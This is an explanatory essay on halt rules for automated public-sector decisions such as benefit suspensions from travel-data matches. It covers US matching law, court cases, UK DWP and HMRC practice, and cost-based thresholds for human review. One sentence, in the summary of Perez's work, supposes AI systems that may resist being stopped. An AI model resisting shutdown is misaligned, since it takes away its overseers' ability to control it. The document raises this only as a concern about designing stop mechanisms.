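# When automated government action must stop: halt rules for uncertain identity, contested data, vulnerable people and unexplained outputs

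## What a stop condition is and what it stops

Public bodies use software to suspend benefit payments, raise debts, flag travellers at borders and refuse applications, often before any official has looked at the file. A stop condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that bars such an automated action until someone has completed a specified check. It works as well on a program that compares two lists of names as on a machine-learning model. Congress wrote a stop condition into American law in 1988 for agencies that compare each other's computer records, and it is still law.

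Dora, an invented claimant, draws a weekly child benefit for her two children. In March she books a one-way flight abroad to stay with her mother, then cancels when one of the children falls ill. The airline has already sent her details to the border authority, which keeps them. In September the benefits agency checks its list of claimants against the border authority's records. The program finds a departure and no return, marks Dora as having emigrated, suspends her benefit the same night and queues a letter asking her to prove that she still lives in the country. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, ran an exercise much like this in 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the travel data recorded passengers' intentions and could include trips they never made.

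In Dora's case, the program first made a match, a finding that two records belong to the same person. It then suspended the payment and queued the letter. Both were automated actions, meaning steps that software carries out without a public servant deciding the individual case. Only the suspension was an adverse action, a step by a public body that takes something from a person or refuses it. The letter means she has to spend an evening looking for documents. The U.S. Code makes a similar distinction. Under its rules on computer matching, with narrow exceptions, an agency may not "suspend, terminate, reduce, or make a final denial of" a payment, or take "other adverse action", because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given her time to contest it.

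A stop condition would have halted the program before the suspension. The trigger is what sets off the halt. The agency suspended Dora's benefit because of the missing return flight, and the trigger is a weakness in that reason, namely that the only evidence she left is a travel record nobody has confirmed. The default outcome is what happens to her while the case is halted; for instance, she keeps receiving the benefit. The restart condition is what someone must show before the agency may resume the halted action, such as a second source that places her abroad.

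So far this is a case-level stop, which halts action against one person. If the travel records turn out to be full of cancelled flights, the agency needs a programme-level stop, which halts the whole system, or one type of action, for everyone. The American statute contains both. Its verification rule protects people one at a time. A separate provision forbids an agency to keep supplying records if it has reason to believe that the receiving agency is skipping the verification, and this ends the matching for everyone. The supplier may not renew the arrangement until the receiving agency has certified that it complied, which is a fairly light condition for restarting.

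### Why stopping is not neutral

The word "stop" is confusing in this field because it can mean two opposite things, both of which sound cautious. An official who says "we stopped the payment while we checked" has stopped a claimant's money, whereas a stop condition stops the official from acting.

Suspending a payment "while we check" is an adverse action like any other. The National Audit Office gives the 2026–27 rates for Child Benefit in the United Kingdom as £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. At those rates, a parent of two loses £44.95 a week, or £359.60 over an eight-week enquiry. Even if the agency pays the arrears in November, Dora has gone without the money in September and October. Many of the people who lose payments this way are eligible. In the HMRC exercise, where payments stopped as soon as an enquiry opened, the authority's chief executive,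 Marks (2026), counted about 14,400 eligible people among some 23,700 closed cases.

Continuing to pay also has a cost. If Dora has emigrated, the agency sends £44.95 a week to someone with no right to it, and may struggle to recover the money from another country. While the agency is unsure, either the claimant or the public purse bears the cost of that uncertainty. A stop condition determines which of them does before a particular case comes up.

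A usable rule must therefore specify exactly which action halts and what continues in the meantime. "No automated decisions in doubtful cases" specifies neither. In Dora's case, the rule should halt the suspension and anything that depends on it, such as a demand for repayment. The payment should continue, and so should the enquiry, since barring the agency from asking questions would protect only people who have in fact left.

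The US Social Security Administration's *Ineligibility Due to Absence from the United States/Developing Presence* (2025), part of the agency's staff manual, has a rule for almost this situation. The rule covers Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for people with little money who are old, blind or disabled, and who lose it after 30 consecutive days outside the country. Staff can look up a recipient's travel history in a government database. They must treat what they find as a third party's report, which is only a lead for further investigation, and may not deny or suspend benefits because of it until they have verified it. For verification, the recipient signs a statement saying when she entered the country, where she lived during the period in question and that she did not leave. She supports it with a return ticket, a passport or similar evidence, or with a signed statement from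 a resident who knows she was there. The resident must give an address and explain how he knows.

Some doubts don't justify a halt. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the same agency to give written notice before it suspends, reduces or ends an SSI payment, unless it has factual information confirming that the recipient has died. The computer-matching statute also makes an exception where waiting out the notice period could threaten public health or safety. A missing return flight falls well short of both exceptions.

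### Where the safe default differs

For a benefit already in payment, the safe default is usually that payment continues, because the person has arranged her life around the money and an agency has already found her eligible. American practice extends this default into the appeal. The Social Security Administration (2025) defines payment continuation as unreduced benefits until there is a decision at the first level of appeal. This protection is weaker than it looks because it depends on the person opening her post and appealing promptly. Under the Social Security Administration's *Appeal and the Right to Goldberg Kelly (GK) Payment Continuation* (2024), someone who appeals within 10 days of receiving the notice should see no gap, while someone who appeals between day 11 and day 60 may see the payment drop before the agency restores it.

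"Leave things as they are" works badly as a default for new applications, because the applicant isn't receiving anything yet. A rule that only bars refusal can leave her waiting for months, and to her a halt without a deadline is hard to tell apart from a refusal. The Social Security Administration's *Citizenship, Alien Status and Residency* (2025), in force since January 2026, extends travel checks to initial SSI claims, before the first payment, and requires staff to verify the record before they decide eligibility. That prevents an unverified travel record from defeating a claim, but it doesn't support the applicant while she waits. The federal statute has a similar gap, at least on its face, since it expressly bars only a "final" denial for an applicant. The default for new claims therefore has to include a deadline for a decision and, for people without other income, perhaps a provisional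 payment.

A stop condition can also let software approve applications but require a person to handle doubtful ones. ETIAS, the European Union's scheme of electronic travel permits for visitors who need no visa, works this way. Under *Creation of the application file and examination of the application*, the chapter of its founding regulation on automated processing, the central system issues a permit automatically if a search of the databases produces no hit. A hit leads to a verification, and if that confirms the hit or leaves doubts about the applicant's identity, the file goes to a national unit for manual processing.

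When a traveller is standing at a border desk, neither admitting her nor sending her home is a safe default, because a wrong admission is hard to reverse and a wrong refusal may make someone lose a job or miss a funeral. A short wait and a better check by a human being make more sense. Where there are doubts about a travel document or its holder, the Schengen Borders Code, the European Union's rules for crossing the external borders of its passport-free area, requires verification of at least one biometric identifier in the passport, such as a fingerprint or facial image. According to the text reproduced by EU Monitor, the guard supervising self-service machines can also refer a traveller to a colleague for reasons of his own. The halt should last minutes, and guards must respect the traveller's dignity throughout, "in particular in cases involving vulnerable persons".

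Even there, the default can be missing. The Entry/Exit System (EES), the EU's biometric register of short-stay visitors, takes fingerprints, which age and some medical treatments can wear away. The law exempts people who physically cannot give fingerprints, but according to The Connexion's *Older Britons struggle with EES due to faded fingerprints*, the European Commission has not specified a single procedure for handling these travellers.

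### Four triggers

Identity is uncertain when the record may not concern this person at all. Another woman with Dora's name and date of birth may have taken the flight, in which case the program has made a false match, treating two people as one. Dora can't correct the other woman's record by proving where she herself travelled, so the agency has to separate the two women first.

Contested data is data that the person disputes or that another record contradicts. Here the booking is Dora's, but the inference from it is wrong. She may say so herself, but the trigger also applies if the agency already holds contradicting evidence, such as payroll records showing her at work in the same city every week since March. Australia's notorious Robodebt scheme acted on such data, raising welfare debts from averaged annual income and leaving claimants to correct the errors.

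The stop condition for likely harm to vulnerable people concerns what the action will do, and it can apply even when the evidence is good. If Dora has no other income, or has a disability that keeps her from answering letters, she could lose her tenancy over a mistake that another family would be able to cope with. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The entry/exit system and fundamental rights* applies a related principle at the border, where people with specific needs, such as children, should not face an additional burden from the system.

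An unexplained output is a result for which the agency cannot give reasons specific to the case. Dora at least has a reason she can disprove: "you flew out in March and did not come back." Suppose the program had instead given her a risk score of 87 out of 100, calculated from several hundred variables. The agency could tell her the score but not what she would have to show to lower it, and its own staff would not know what to check.

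### Perez's four questions

In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that any arrangement for stopping something has to answer four questions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Perez is mainly concerned with AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, but draws on examples from escalators, chemical plants and railways. Perez finds that laws requiring a means of stopping AI mostly leave these questions open. The questions also apply well to a benefits office.

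How much a stop can interrupt depends on its timing and on how far the action has spread. Before the nightly payment file goes to the bank, the agency can lift the suspension and Dora will never notice. The next morning it can only send a late payment. Meanwhile the flag may have set off a repayment calculation or reached the office that pays her housing support. Perez points out that an operator cannot simply switch off a chemical plant, because the running process controls heat and pressure, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. Likewise, a halted AI system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and someone has to close each of them. A programme-level stop order therefore has to cover the payments as well as the matching software. If the agency responds to a scandal by turning off only the software, it prevents new suspensions, but everyone whose money has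 already stopped stays without it.

The person who sees the problem usually lacks the power to stop the action. Dora rings the helpline. The clerk who answers can hear children in the background and believes her, but can only add a note to the file. California addressed a similar gap after the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond by requiring refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. A benefits agency could adopt almost the same rule.

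It could also let Dora stop the action herself by disputing it, much as anyone on an escalator can press the red button. People who really have emigrated could dispute the action too. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him. In London, anyone can use the buttons, but people who do so without reasonable cause can be fined. London's approach seems better for benefits. People who make false statements to keep a payment running can face consequences afterwards, whereas an agency that hides the right to object also loses honest objections.

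A stop rule can require either Dora to prove the record wrong or the agency to prove it right. Process plants set their shutdown thresholds in advance so that nobody argues about them while the pressure is rising. An agency can likewise adopt a rule that always halts a suspension based on a travel record with no second source. Dora then doesn't have to prove anything to get the halt, but the rule should require stronger evidence to end it.

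The case is most lopsided in whose knowledge counts. Dora knows better than anyone whether she is at home, yet the program gave all the weight to a database. The SSI rules give her word much more weight, since she can answer a government travel record with a signed statement and a neighbour's confirmation. But the Social Security Administration forbids its staff to copy or print the screen that shows the travel results, and has them refer anyone who asks to the border agency. A recipient can therefore contest the record but cannot get a copy of it from the office using it against her.

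The comparison with machines is limited because an automated government action may be technically easy to stop. A refinery is hard to stop because of physics, and Perez worries about AI systems that may resist being stopped, but restoring a suspended benefit may take one official a few keystrokes. When it takes months, the reason is more likely to be who has authority and whose word is believed than the software.

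### One rule written out

The following rule covers Dora's case. Its 30-day period comes from the U.S. Code, which sets that period for matching programmes that have no other period specified. Since March 2026, HMRC has similarly given claimants a month to prove eligibility before it suspends payment.

| Part of the rule | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A travel record suggests that a claimant has left the country, and no second source confirms it. |
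| Action barred | Suspending, reducing or ending the payment; demanding repayment; passing the flag to another agency as fact. |
| Default outcome | The benefit continues in full. The agency may write, telephone and consult other records. |
| Who clears it | A named official with power to change the result, who has a second source confirming the absence, has read any reply and records the reasons. |
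| Deadline | 30 days from the day the agency sends its letter. |
| If the deadline passes | Payment continues for 30 more days while the official tries another way of reaching the claimant. The official then decides on the evidence; silence alone does not count as confirmation. |

People will argue most about the last row. Without it, an overworked office can leave the halt in place for years and keep paying someone who left long ago. A harsher version that ended payment automatically on day 31 would only delay the suspension of everyone who missed a letter.

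How to fill in the rows depends on a view of what government may do while it is unsure. One view is that the agency may take nothing from a person until it has confirmed the facts. Another is that it may act first, as long as it corrects mistakes quickly and makes up the loss. Others would set the threshold by comparing the damage from a wrong suspension with the money lost in a wrong payment. And some would leave the decision to an official, however accurate the software becomes.

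## Check first, or act first and correct later

People who would check first and people who would act first disagree about whether paying Dora her arrears in November settles the matter. American courts have taken both views, in two decisions six years apart.

### Why a hearing afterwards can come too late

The check-first view owes most to the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New Yorkers sued because officials had cut off their welfare or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing drug addiction counselling, though he said he did not use drugs. Officials restored the money the day after he filed his complaint, apparently without determining whether this was true.

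When the suits began, New York stopped people's aid without first giving them notice or a hearing. It then adopted a procedure that looks careful compared with a program that suspends payments overnight. A caseworker with doubts had to discuss them with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that aid should end, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, the aid stopped at once. The recipient could then have a full hearing before an independent state officer and, if he won, get all the money back. The rules gave the state 10 working days to hold this hearing and 12 more to decide, but it came out in oral argument that the state did not keep to those limits.

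The US Supreme Court found the procedure inadequate, mainly because of its timing. Someone whose aid stops during a dispute may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court thought this set welfare apart from nearly everything else a government can withdraw, such as a contract or a tax exemption. Poverty also makes the decision harder to contest, since someone who must spend the day finding food has less time to fight a welfare office. A hearing after aid stops therefore helps them less than the same hearing held before. The state loses too, because it set up the scheme to keep eligible people fed and housed.

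The Court required a fairly modest hearing. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, speak in person to whoever decides, question adverse witnesses and be allowed to bring a lawyer if he can find one. The person deciding must not have taken part in the original decision, and must give reasons and say what evidence he used. The Court accepted New York's seven-day notice letter but rejected its procedure because recipients could answer only in writing, which the Court called unrealistic for most of them, given their schooling. A state could avoid the extra hearing by continuing to pay until the full one.

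Officials had argued that stopping payments promptly protects public money, and that hearings for everyone would waste effort because most people accept a termination without a challenge. The Court conceded that money paid to ineligible people before a hearing is probably lost, since they are likely to have nothing the state could collect, but it answered that the state should hold hearings quickly.

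Justice Black, dissenting, thought that answer far too easy. Officials add names to the rolls in a hurry to relieve suffering, so the rolls contain mistakes, and some people draw aid knowing that they don't qualify. Under the majority's rule, the government had to keep paying them money "that it does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". Black also objected that the majority had decided the case by weighing competing interests. The Constitution doesn't set out how to weigh them, he argued, so no one could predict the result in the next case.

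### What the 1988 Act requires, step by step

The New York caseworkers knew the people whose aid they stopped, but by the 1980s agencies were comparing whole files of records. Congress enacted the verification rule in the U.S. Code as part of the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988.

Before any program runs, the two agencies must sign a written agreement that sets out the purpose of the matching, the data they will use, a specific estimate of the savings, how they will verify the results, and any findings on the accuracy of the records. A Data Integrity Board of senior officials must approve the agreement. It lasts at most 18 months, and the board may extend it by a year.

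Suppose the program finds a bank account holding $8,000 in the name of a woman whose benefit has a savings limit. Independent verification means the agency must investigate and confirm the specific information it wants to use against her. For money, the U.S. Code requires the agency to confirm the amount, whether she actually has or had access to it for her own use, and when she had it. Each check catches a different mistake. The balance may be out of date, she may only be a signatory on her father's account, or she may have inherited the money last month, in which case it has no bearing on the benefit she drew last year.

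The notice and the time to contest it come next, and only after that may the agency reduce or stop the payment.

The Act allows broad exceptions to this sequence. Besides the exception for threats to public health or safety, it lets a Data Integrity Board waive independent verification, but not notice, if the information only identifies a person and gives the amount another agency pays her, and the board is highly confident that it is accurate. That seems reasonable, since an agency usually knows what it pays. The Act does not cover some matches at all, including those for tax administration, those by criminal investigators who already have a named suspect, and those by the federal health department to look for fraud, waste and abuse. It also defines an "individual" as a citizen or lawful permanent resident, so it gives none of these protections to someone living in the country on a temporary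 visa.

The federal government loosened the first step, the matching agreement, in 2025. On 3 September, the Treasury Secretary authorised a four-year waiver of the agreement for Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that agencies use to screen people and companies before paying them (Federal Register, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) still requires agencies to verify each match and notify the person. In place of the waived agreement, agencies sign a simpler one, which must cover verification and security but need not include an estimate of savings or an assessment of how accurate the records are.

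The Department of Health and Human Services' *Privacy Act of 1974; Matching Program* (2026) applied the waiver to everyone who receives the department's grants through its main payment system. The Treasury system reports a "potentially matching record", and the office that made the grant reviews it before deciding whether to act. So the check on each person has survived an administration that was keen to remove obstacles to sharing data. But the waiver reduces what agencies must find out beforehand, so an agency can verify every hit and still be slow to discover that most of them are wrong.

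### When the mistake is in the program

Checking each case works well when the mistake is about a fact. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes mistakes in the rules themselves. Colorado's benefits software used more than 900 rules that the state had never put out for public comment. It ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) by applying income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. It refused food stamps to people with old drug convictions, which was against Colorado law. It also required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars.

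American agencies normally publish a draft rule and invite comments before adopting it, and when they apply it, they give the person affected notice and a chance to be heard. Citron has argued since 2008 that automation combines making rules with deciding cases. A programmer who turns a statute into code makes rules by settling whatever the statute left vague, and the code then applies those rules to thousands of people. Nobody outside the agency had a chance to comment on the rules, and claimants who lose under them get no explanation, so the safeguards on both rulemaking and individual decisions disappear.

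This argument strengthens the check-first view, but it also shows that checking individual cases is not enough. If the income limit in the code is wrong, a patient who gets a hearing may win, but the program will make the same error with the next patient. An official who "verifies" the case by comparing the patient's income with the limit on the screen will confirm the error every time. Someone has to check the rules before the program runs, and a wrong rule calls for a programme-level stop.

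An agency can act first and correct later only if it can find its errors. If it can, a coded error may be easier to correct than a caseworker's bad habits, since one change fixes it for everybody. But Calo and Citron report that benefits systems often kept no record that would let anyone reconstruct the reason for a decision. In Arkansas, where an algorithm replaced nurses' home visits in 2016, the software reduced an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect its errors. An agency in that position cannot promise to correct its errors later. Calo and Citron would still have agencies use software, but want them to choose tools that add to their expertise.

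### Why the Court let Eldridge's benefit stop

Black had warned that nobody could predict how the interests would be weighed next, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the US Supreme Court weighed them in the government's favor. Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefit since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire. He answered that he was no better and named his doctors. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had the evidence it needed. His benefit stopped after July. He could ask for reconsideration and eventually a hearing,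 but he would not receive the benefit in the meantime. He sued, relying on *Goldberg*.

The Court decided the case by weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure takes that interest away by mistake, and how much a further safeguard would reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the further safeguard

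The US Supreme Court reasoned that Eldridge stood to lose only the use of the money while he waited, because he would get full arrears if he won. Unlike welfare, disability benefit does not depend on need. A disabled worker may have savings, private insurance or a spouse who earns, and if his family falls below subsistence he can turn to other public help. The Court admitted that the hardship might still be significant, because a decision after a hearing came more than a year after cutoff and the recipient was by definition unable to work. A footnote gives the median liquid assets of disabled workers' families in 1965 as $940, which suggests that many had little savings to rely on.

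The Court thought an oral hearing would do little to reduce the risk of error, because doctors' reports suit a written procedure. The agency seldom has to judge whether somebody is lying, and physicians can explain their findings in writing better than most welfare recipients can explain their case. Eldridge's representative could also see everything the agency relied on.

The two sides disagreed widely about how often the agency was wrong. Among people who lost at reconsideration and appealed again, 58.6% won. The government preferred to count all adverse decisions, of which officials eventually reversed 12.2%. About three quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, after a median of two months, and leaving them out brought the rate down to 3.3%. The 58.6% figure covers only people who appealed twice, who probably had better cases than the rest. The government's method counts the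 decision as correct whenever someone gave up, which is a doubtful assumption about sick people without an income. The US Supreme Court gave neither side's figures much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal need not mean the first decision was careless.

The Court also considered the cost. If payments continued until a hearing, most people would ask for one to keep the money coming. The government had a right to recover overpayments, but the Court expected it to recover little. Because any welfare programme has limited funds, money spent on people who are probably ineligible "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". The Court held that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his benefit stopped. Justices Brennan and Marshall dissented.

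*Mathews* is weak support for acting first in a case like Dora's. Before Eldridge's payments stopped, he had received a questionnaire, a tentative decision with reasons and an invitation to reply, and he had replied. He was refused only an oral hearing. The Court relied on those earlier steps when it called the risk of error acceptable. A program that suspends a payment the night it finds a match includes none of them.

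### The practical case for acting first

The argument for acting first that has lasted best is that an agency can pay arrears out of its own budget if it wrongly stops a payment, but may be unable to recover the money if it wrongly continues one. The recipient may have spent it and have nothing left to repay it with. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

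Acting late can hurt the claimant too. If Dora really had moved abroad without realising that this ended her entitlement, a year of continued payments at £44.95 a week would leave her owing £2,337.40. The Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP blocks £1 billion in incorrect payments* defends checks on existing claims partly as a way of keeping people out of debt.

Recovery has become easier since 1976, at least in Britain, which somewhat weakens this argument. *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, from the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, notes that since December 2025 the DWP has been able in some cases to take money people owe directly from their accounts without a court order. The department still can't recover anything from an empty account, and the power gives it another way to make mistakes. The committee reports that the DWP wrongly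 recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid after issuing flawed guidance, and pursued some of them for debts. Finding them all means reviewing 200,000 cases and will take about two years, so corrections could take until 2028.

Tax officials at HMRC gave a different reason for suspending child benefit before asking any questions. In an internal report to the Cabinet Office in November 2025, they defended the practice as protecting public funds and as "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". The Detail obtained the report through a freedom of information request and described it in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The argument has some merit, because a letter asking for documents can go unanswered for weeks, whereas a parent notices quickly when the money doesn't arrive.

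But stopping payment to make people reply works by hurting them, and it does the most harm to those who depend on the money most. Defending it also means assuming that most of the people affected are not entitled to the money. The same report still forecast that around 64% of the cases would prove ineligible, although most of the families were eligible. A letter that gives the date on which payment will stop gives people nearly as much reason to reply without taking their money first, and HMRC now gives a month's warning this way.

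The last practical argument against checking first is delay. If officials must confirm every flag before acting, flags pile up and wrong payments continue. The DWP set itself a target of 5,930 full-time staff to review existing claims for a single benefit. An agency with a few dozen investigators and 20,000 flags can't interview everybody this year.

Still, some checks can be done without an interview. A computer can quickly compare a travel record with payroll data, and HMRC did this in its pilot before dropping the check. Quick checks like this could clear many of the easy cases and leave investigators to handle the rest. The complaint about cost is fair against giving everyone a full hearing, but even *Goldberg* required hearings only for people who wanted them.

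### Choosing a case for review

Some officials would say that most of this dispute misunderstands their software, which only picks out cases for a public servant to review. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* makes this argument about a scheme the department began using in October 2026. The scheme makes banks flag accounts whose holders may have too much in savings or may have stayed abroad too long. The department says a flag is not a sign of wrongdoing and does not settle anyone's entitlement.

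The best evidence on this comes from the Department for Work and Pensions' Targeted Case Reviews. Since 2022, staff have been reviewing existing claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. A claimant gets a notification in her online account asking for proof of identity and other documents. An agent checks them, corrects the claim if necessary and refers suspected fraud to investigators. The department insists that the reviews themselves are not fraud investigations.

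In late 2026 a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spokesperson told IBTimes UK, for its article *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, that the reviews had saved £1.7 billion. Critics answer that only 21% of them find an error. The article credits that percentage to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, but it comes from the DWP's own *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which covers the period to March 2025 and gives the following figures. The last column divides the estimated saving by the number of reviews.

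| Year | Reviews completed | Reviews finding an error | Estimated saving | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% | £37 million | £1,530 |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% | £230 million | £1,140 |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% | £901 million | £980 |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 21% | £1,168 million | £1,020 |

The savings are estimates, and only part of them is money that the department found it had already overpaid. When an agent finds an overpayment, the Department for Work and Pensions also estimates the future saving by multiplying the weekly or monthly overpayment by the time it assumes the error would otherwise have lasted. If the claimant would have reported the change herself a month later, most of that estimate counts payments that would never have been made. Counting each prevented payment in the year when it would have gone out, the department had saved £581 million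 by March 2025, half the headline total but still more than its forecast of £525 million. The spokesperson's £1.7 billion is a later figure and presumably rests on similar assumptions.

The 21% also includes people whom the department was underpaying, so the share of reviews that uncovered an overpayment must be lower, though underpaid claimants gain from a review. In the remaining 906,340 reviews, the claimant went through the process and the agent found nothing wrong. *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) warned early on that a review is likely to cause some distress and will create paperwork for claimants, many of whom are vulnerable. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and came away with serious doubts about whether the scheme can stay fair as it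 grows. Twenty-two interviews can't show how common bad experiences are among a million reviews, but they are the first research of this kind on the scheme.

The reviews are weaker evidence for acting first than the savings suggest, because the DWP says its staff ask for documents and check them before correcting a claim. If it had suspended payments to everyone it selected in 2024–25, about four in five would have lost money although their claims were correct. The savings do show that an agency can check first on a very large scale.

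They also show why the department wants to select cases better. As the reviews expanded, the share that found an error fell, and so did the saving per review. The National Audit Office notes that the 20% for 2024–25 was lower than the department had expected. A machine-learning model that put the most likely errors first could spare many people a pointless review. In late 2026 the DWP disclosed that it was testing one. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the model would help officials prioritise cases, and the department promised that a member of staff would always make the decision. It will not disclose all the model's criteria because it fears that people would use them to avoid detection.

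According to IBTimes UK, the Administrative Fairness Lab objected that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. An earlier model, which screened requests for advances (early payments of Universal Credit), gives some idea of the likely savings. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs in which DWP put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them. That model had a different task, and the new one may do much better.

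Selection, like the letter to Dora, is an automated action, but it is not adverse as long as the payment continues. If the payment stops because a claimant didn't upload her documents in time, the software's selection has in effect taken away her benefit, although nobody has decided that she was ineligible. A stop condition for a selection tool should therefore bar any suspension based only on the selection and a missed deadline.

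### Where the two views part

Few people hold either view without exceptions. Even in *Goldberg*, the US Supreme Court accepted that officials may seize food unfit to eat before holding a hearing. Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts an agency could find out.

The most important consideration is how often the flags are wrong, which agencies often learn only at the end. Suspending payments as soon as a case is flagged is much easier to defend if 99 in 100 flags are right than if only one in five is. The error rate has to come from a properly checked sample that includes people who never replied. Otherwise the agency will treat silence as proof that it was right, much as the 3.3% in *Mathews* counted people who never appealed. HMRC's forecast of 64% shows the danger of relying on an expected rate. Even with a reliable error rate, people can still disagree about how many wrongful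 suspensions they would accept to prevent one wrongful payment.

Whether the harm is reversible depends on who the claimant is and how fast the agency works. Arrears will cover most of the loss for a family with two salaries, but they won't restore a lost tenancy. The Court distinguished welfare from disability benefit on roughly this ground, but child benefit goes to families of both kinds, and a program that checks only travel records can't tell them apart. Faster correction would help everyone, but few agencies seem to measure how long it takes. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to reinstate payments.

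An agency that acts first also depends on people being able to answer. Eldridge's doctors could write to the agency for him, but most of the welfare recipients in New York could not make their case in writing. A claimant today may have to notice a message in an online account, find her documents and upload them from a phone. DWP witnesses have told a House of Commons committee that the case reviews will extend to pension credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes, some of whom will find these steps harder. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, cites a 2023 reply in which the department said it does not record how long it takes to reach the people under review.

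## Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

Suppose the agency knew how likely it was that Dora had emigrated, how much a wrongful suspension would hurt her and what an official's time costs. It could then work out whether to suspend her benefit, drop the matter or have someone look into it. People who take this view want software to halt whenever the harm from the mistakes a check would prevent outweighs the expense of checking, so they have no general preference for checking first or acting first.

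### Chow's reject option

The idea comes from early machines for reading printed characters. A smudged 3 can look like an 8, and a machine that always guesses will sometimes guess wrong. Chow (1957) treated this as a problem of risk, giving weights to errors, to correct readings and to rejections, meaning characters that the machine declines to read. (Rejection in this sense has nothing to do with refusing an applicant.)

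Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under what is now called Chow's rule, if a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. For a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, it answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise declines. If c is 0.5 or more, declining is never better than answering, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

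Medicine has a similar rule. In Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor withholds treatment if the disease is unlikely enough, treats without testing if it is likely enough, and orders a test only when the probability falls between those two thresholds, because tests carry risks of their own. A benefits agency faces much the same choice, with official review in place of the test.

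### Three choices and what each costs

Let p be the chance that the adverse action is right, which here means that Dora has emigrated. Let W be the cost of a wrongful action, M the cost of missing a valid case and r the cost of official review. If the agency suspends her benefit automatically, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it drops the case, the expected cost is pM. If an official reviews the case and always gets it right, the cost is r.

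Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost gives a three-way rule. The agency should act automatically only when (1 − p)W ≤ r, or p ≥ 1 − r/W. It should drop the case when pM ≤ r, or p ≤ r/M. Otherwise it should halt for review. If r is so high that both conditions hold at once, the agency should skip the review, act if p is above W/(W + M), and drop the case otherwise.

In an example with invented figures, r is £40 and W is £400, so the software may act alone only when p is at least 1 − 40/400, or 0.90. If M is £800, the agency should drop the case when p is 0.05 or less.

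| Chance that the action is right | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of dropping | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | £20 | £760 | £40 | Act |
| 0.60 | £160 | £480 | £40 | Review |
| 0.03 | £388 | £24 | £40 | Drop |

M has no effect on the upper cut-off. However much the agency loses to people who have emigrated, it gains nothing by suspending a doubtful case automatically if an official can settle it quickly for £40.

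W consists of the late rent, the borrowing, the hours on the phone and the staff time spent putting things right. It excludes the benefit withheld, since Dora eventually gets her arrears. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the department's system sending high-scoring claims to a human reviewer while payment pauses. In such a system, the cost of review, r, also has to include the harm the pause does to people whose claims are correct.

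### Poorer households and fallible reviewers

A single W for everyone would be a mistake, because losing £45 a week hurts some families much more than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies from case to case, and W can vary in the same way.

The UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026*, has a formula for how much more a pound matters to poorer people. It divides the national median household income by the group's median, both adjusted for household size, and raises the result to the power 1.3. The Treasury intends the formula for comparing policies, not for single cases, but it indicates roughly how large an adjustment might be. For households on half the national median, the weight is about 2.46. Multiplying W by this weight raises it from £400 to £985 and the cut-off from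 0.90 to 0.96.

For households on twice the median, W falls to £162 and the cut-off to 0.75. The same evidence could then be enough to stop a well-off family's benefit without a human check, but not a poor family's. An agency might reasonably use the weight only to raise W. The formula also leaves out harms such as a lost tenancy, which the agency would have to add separately.

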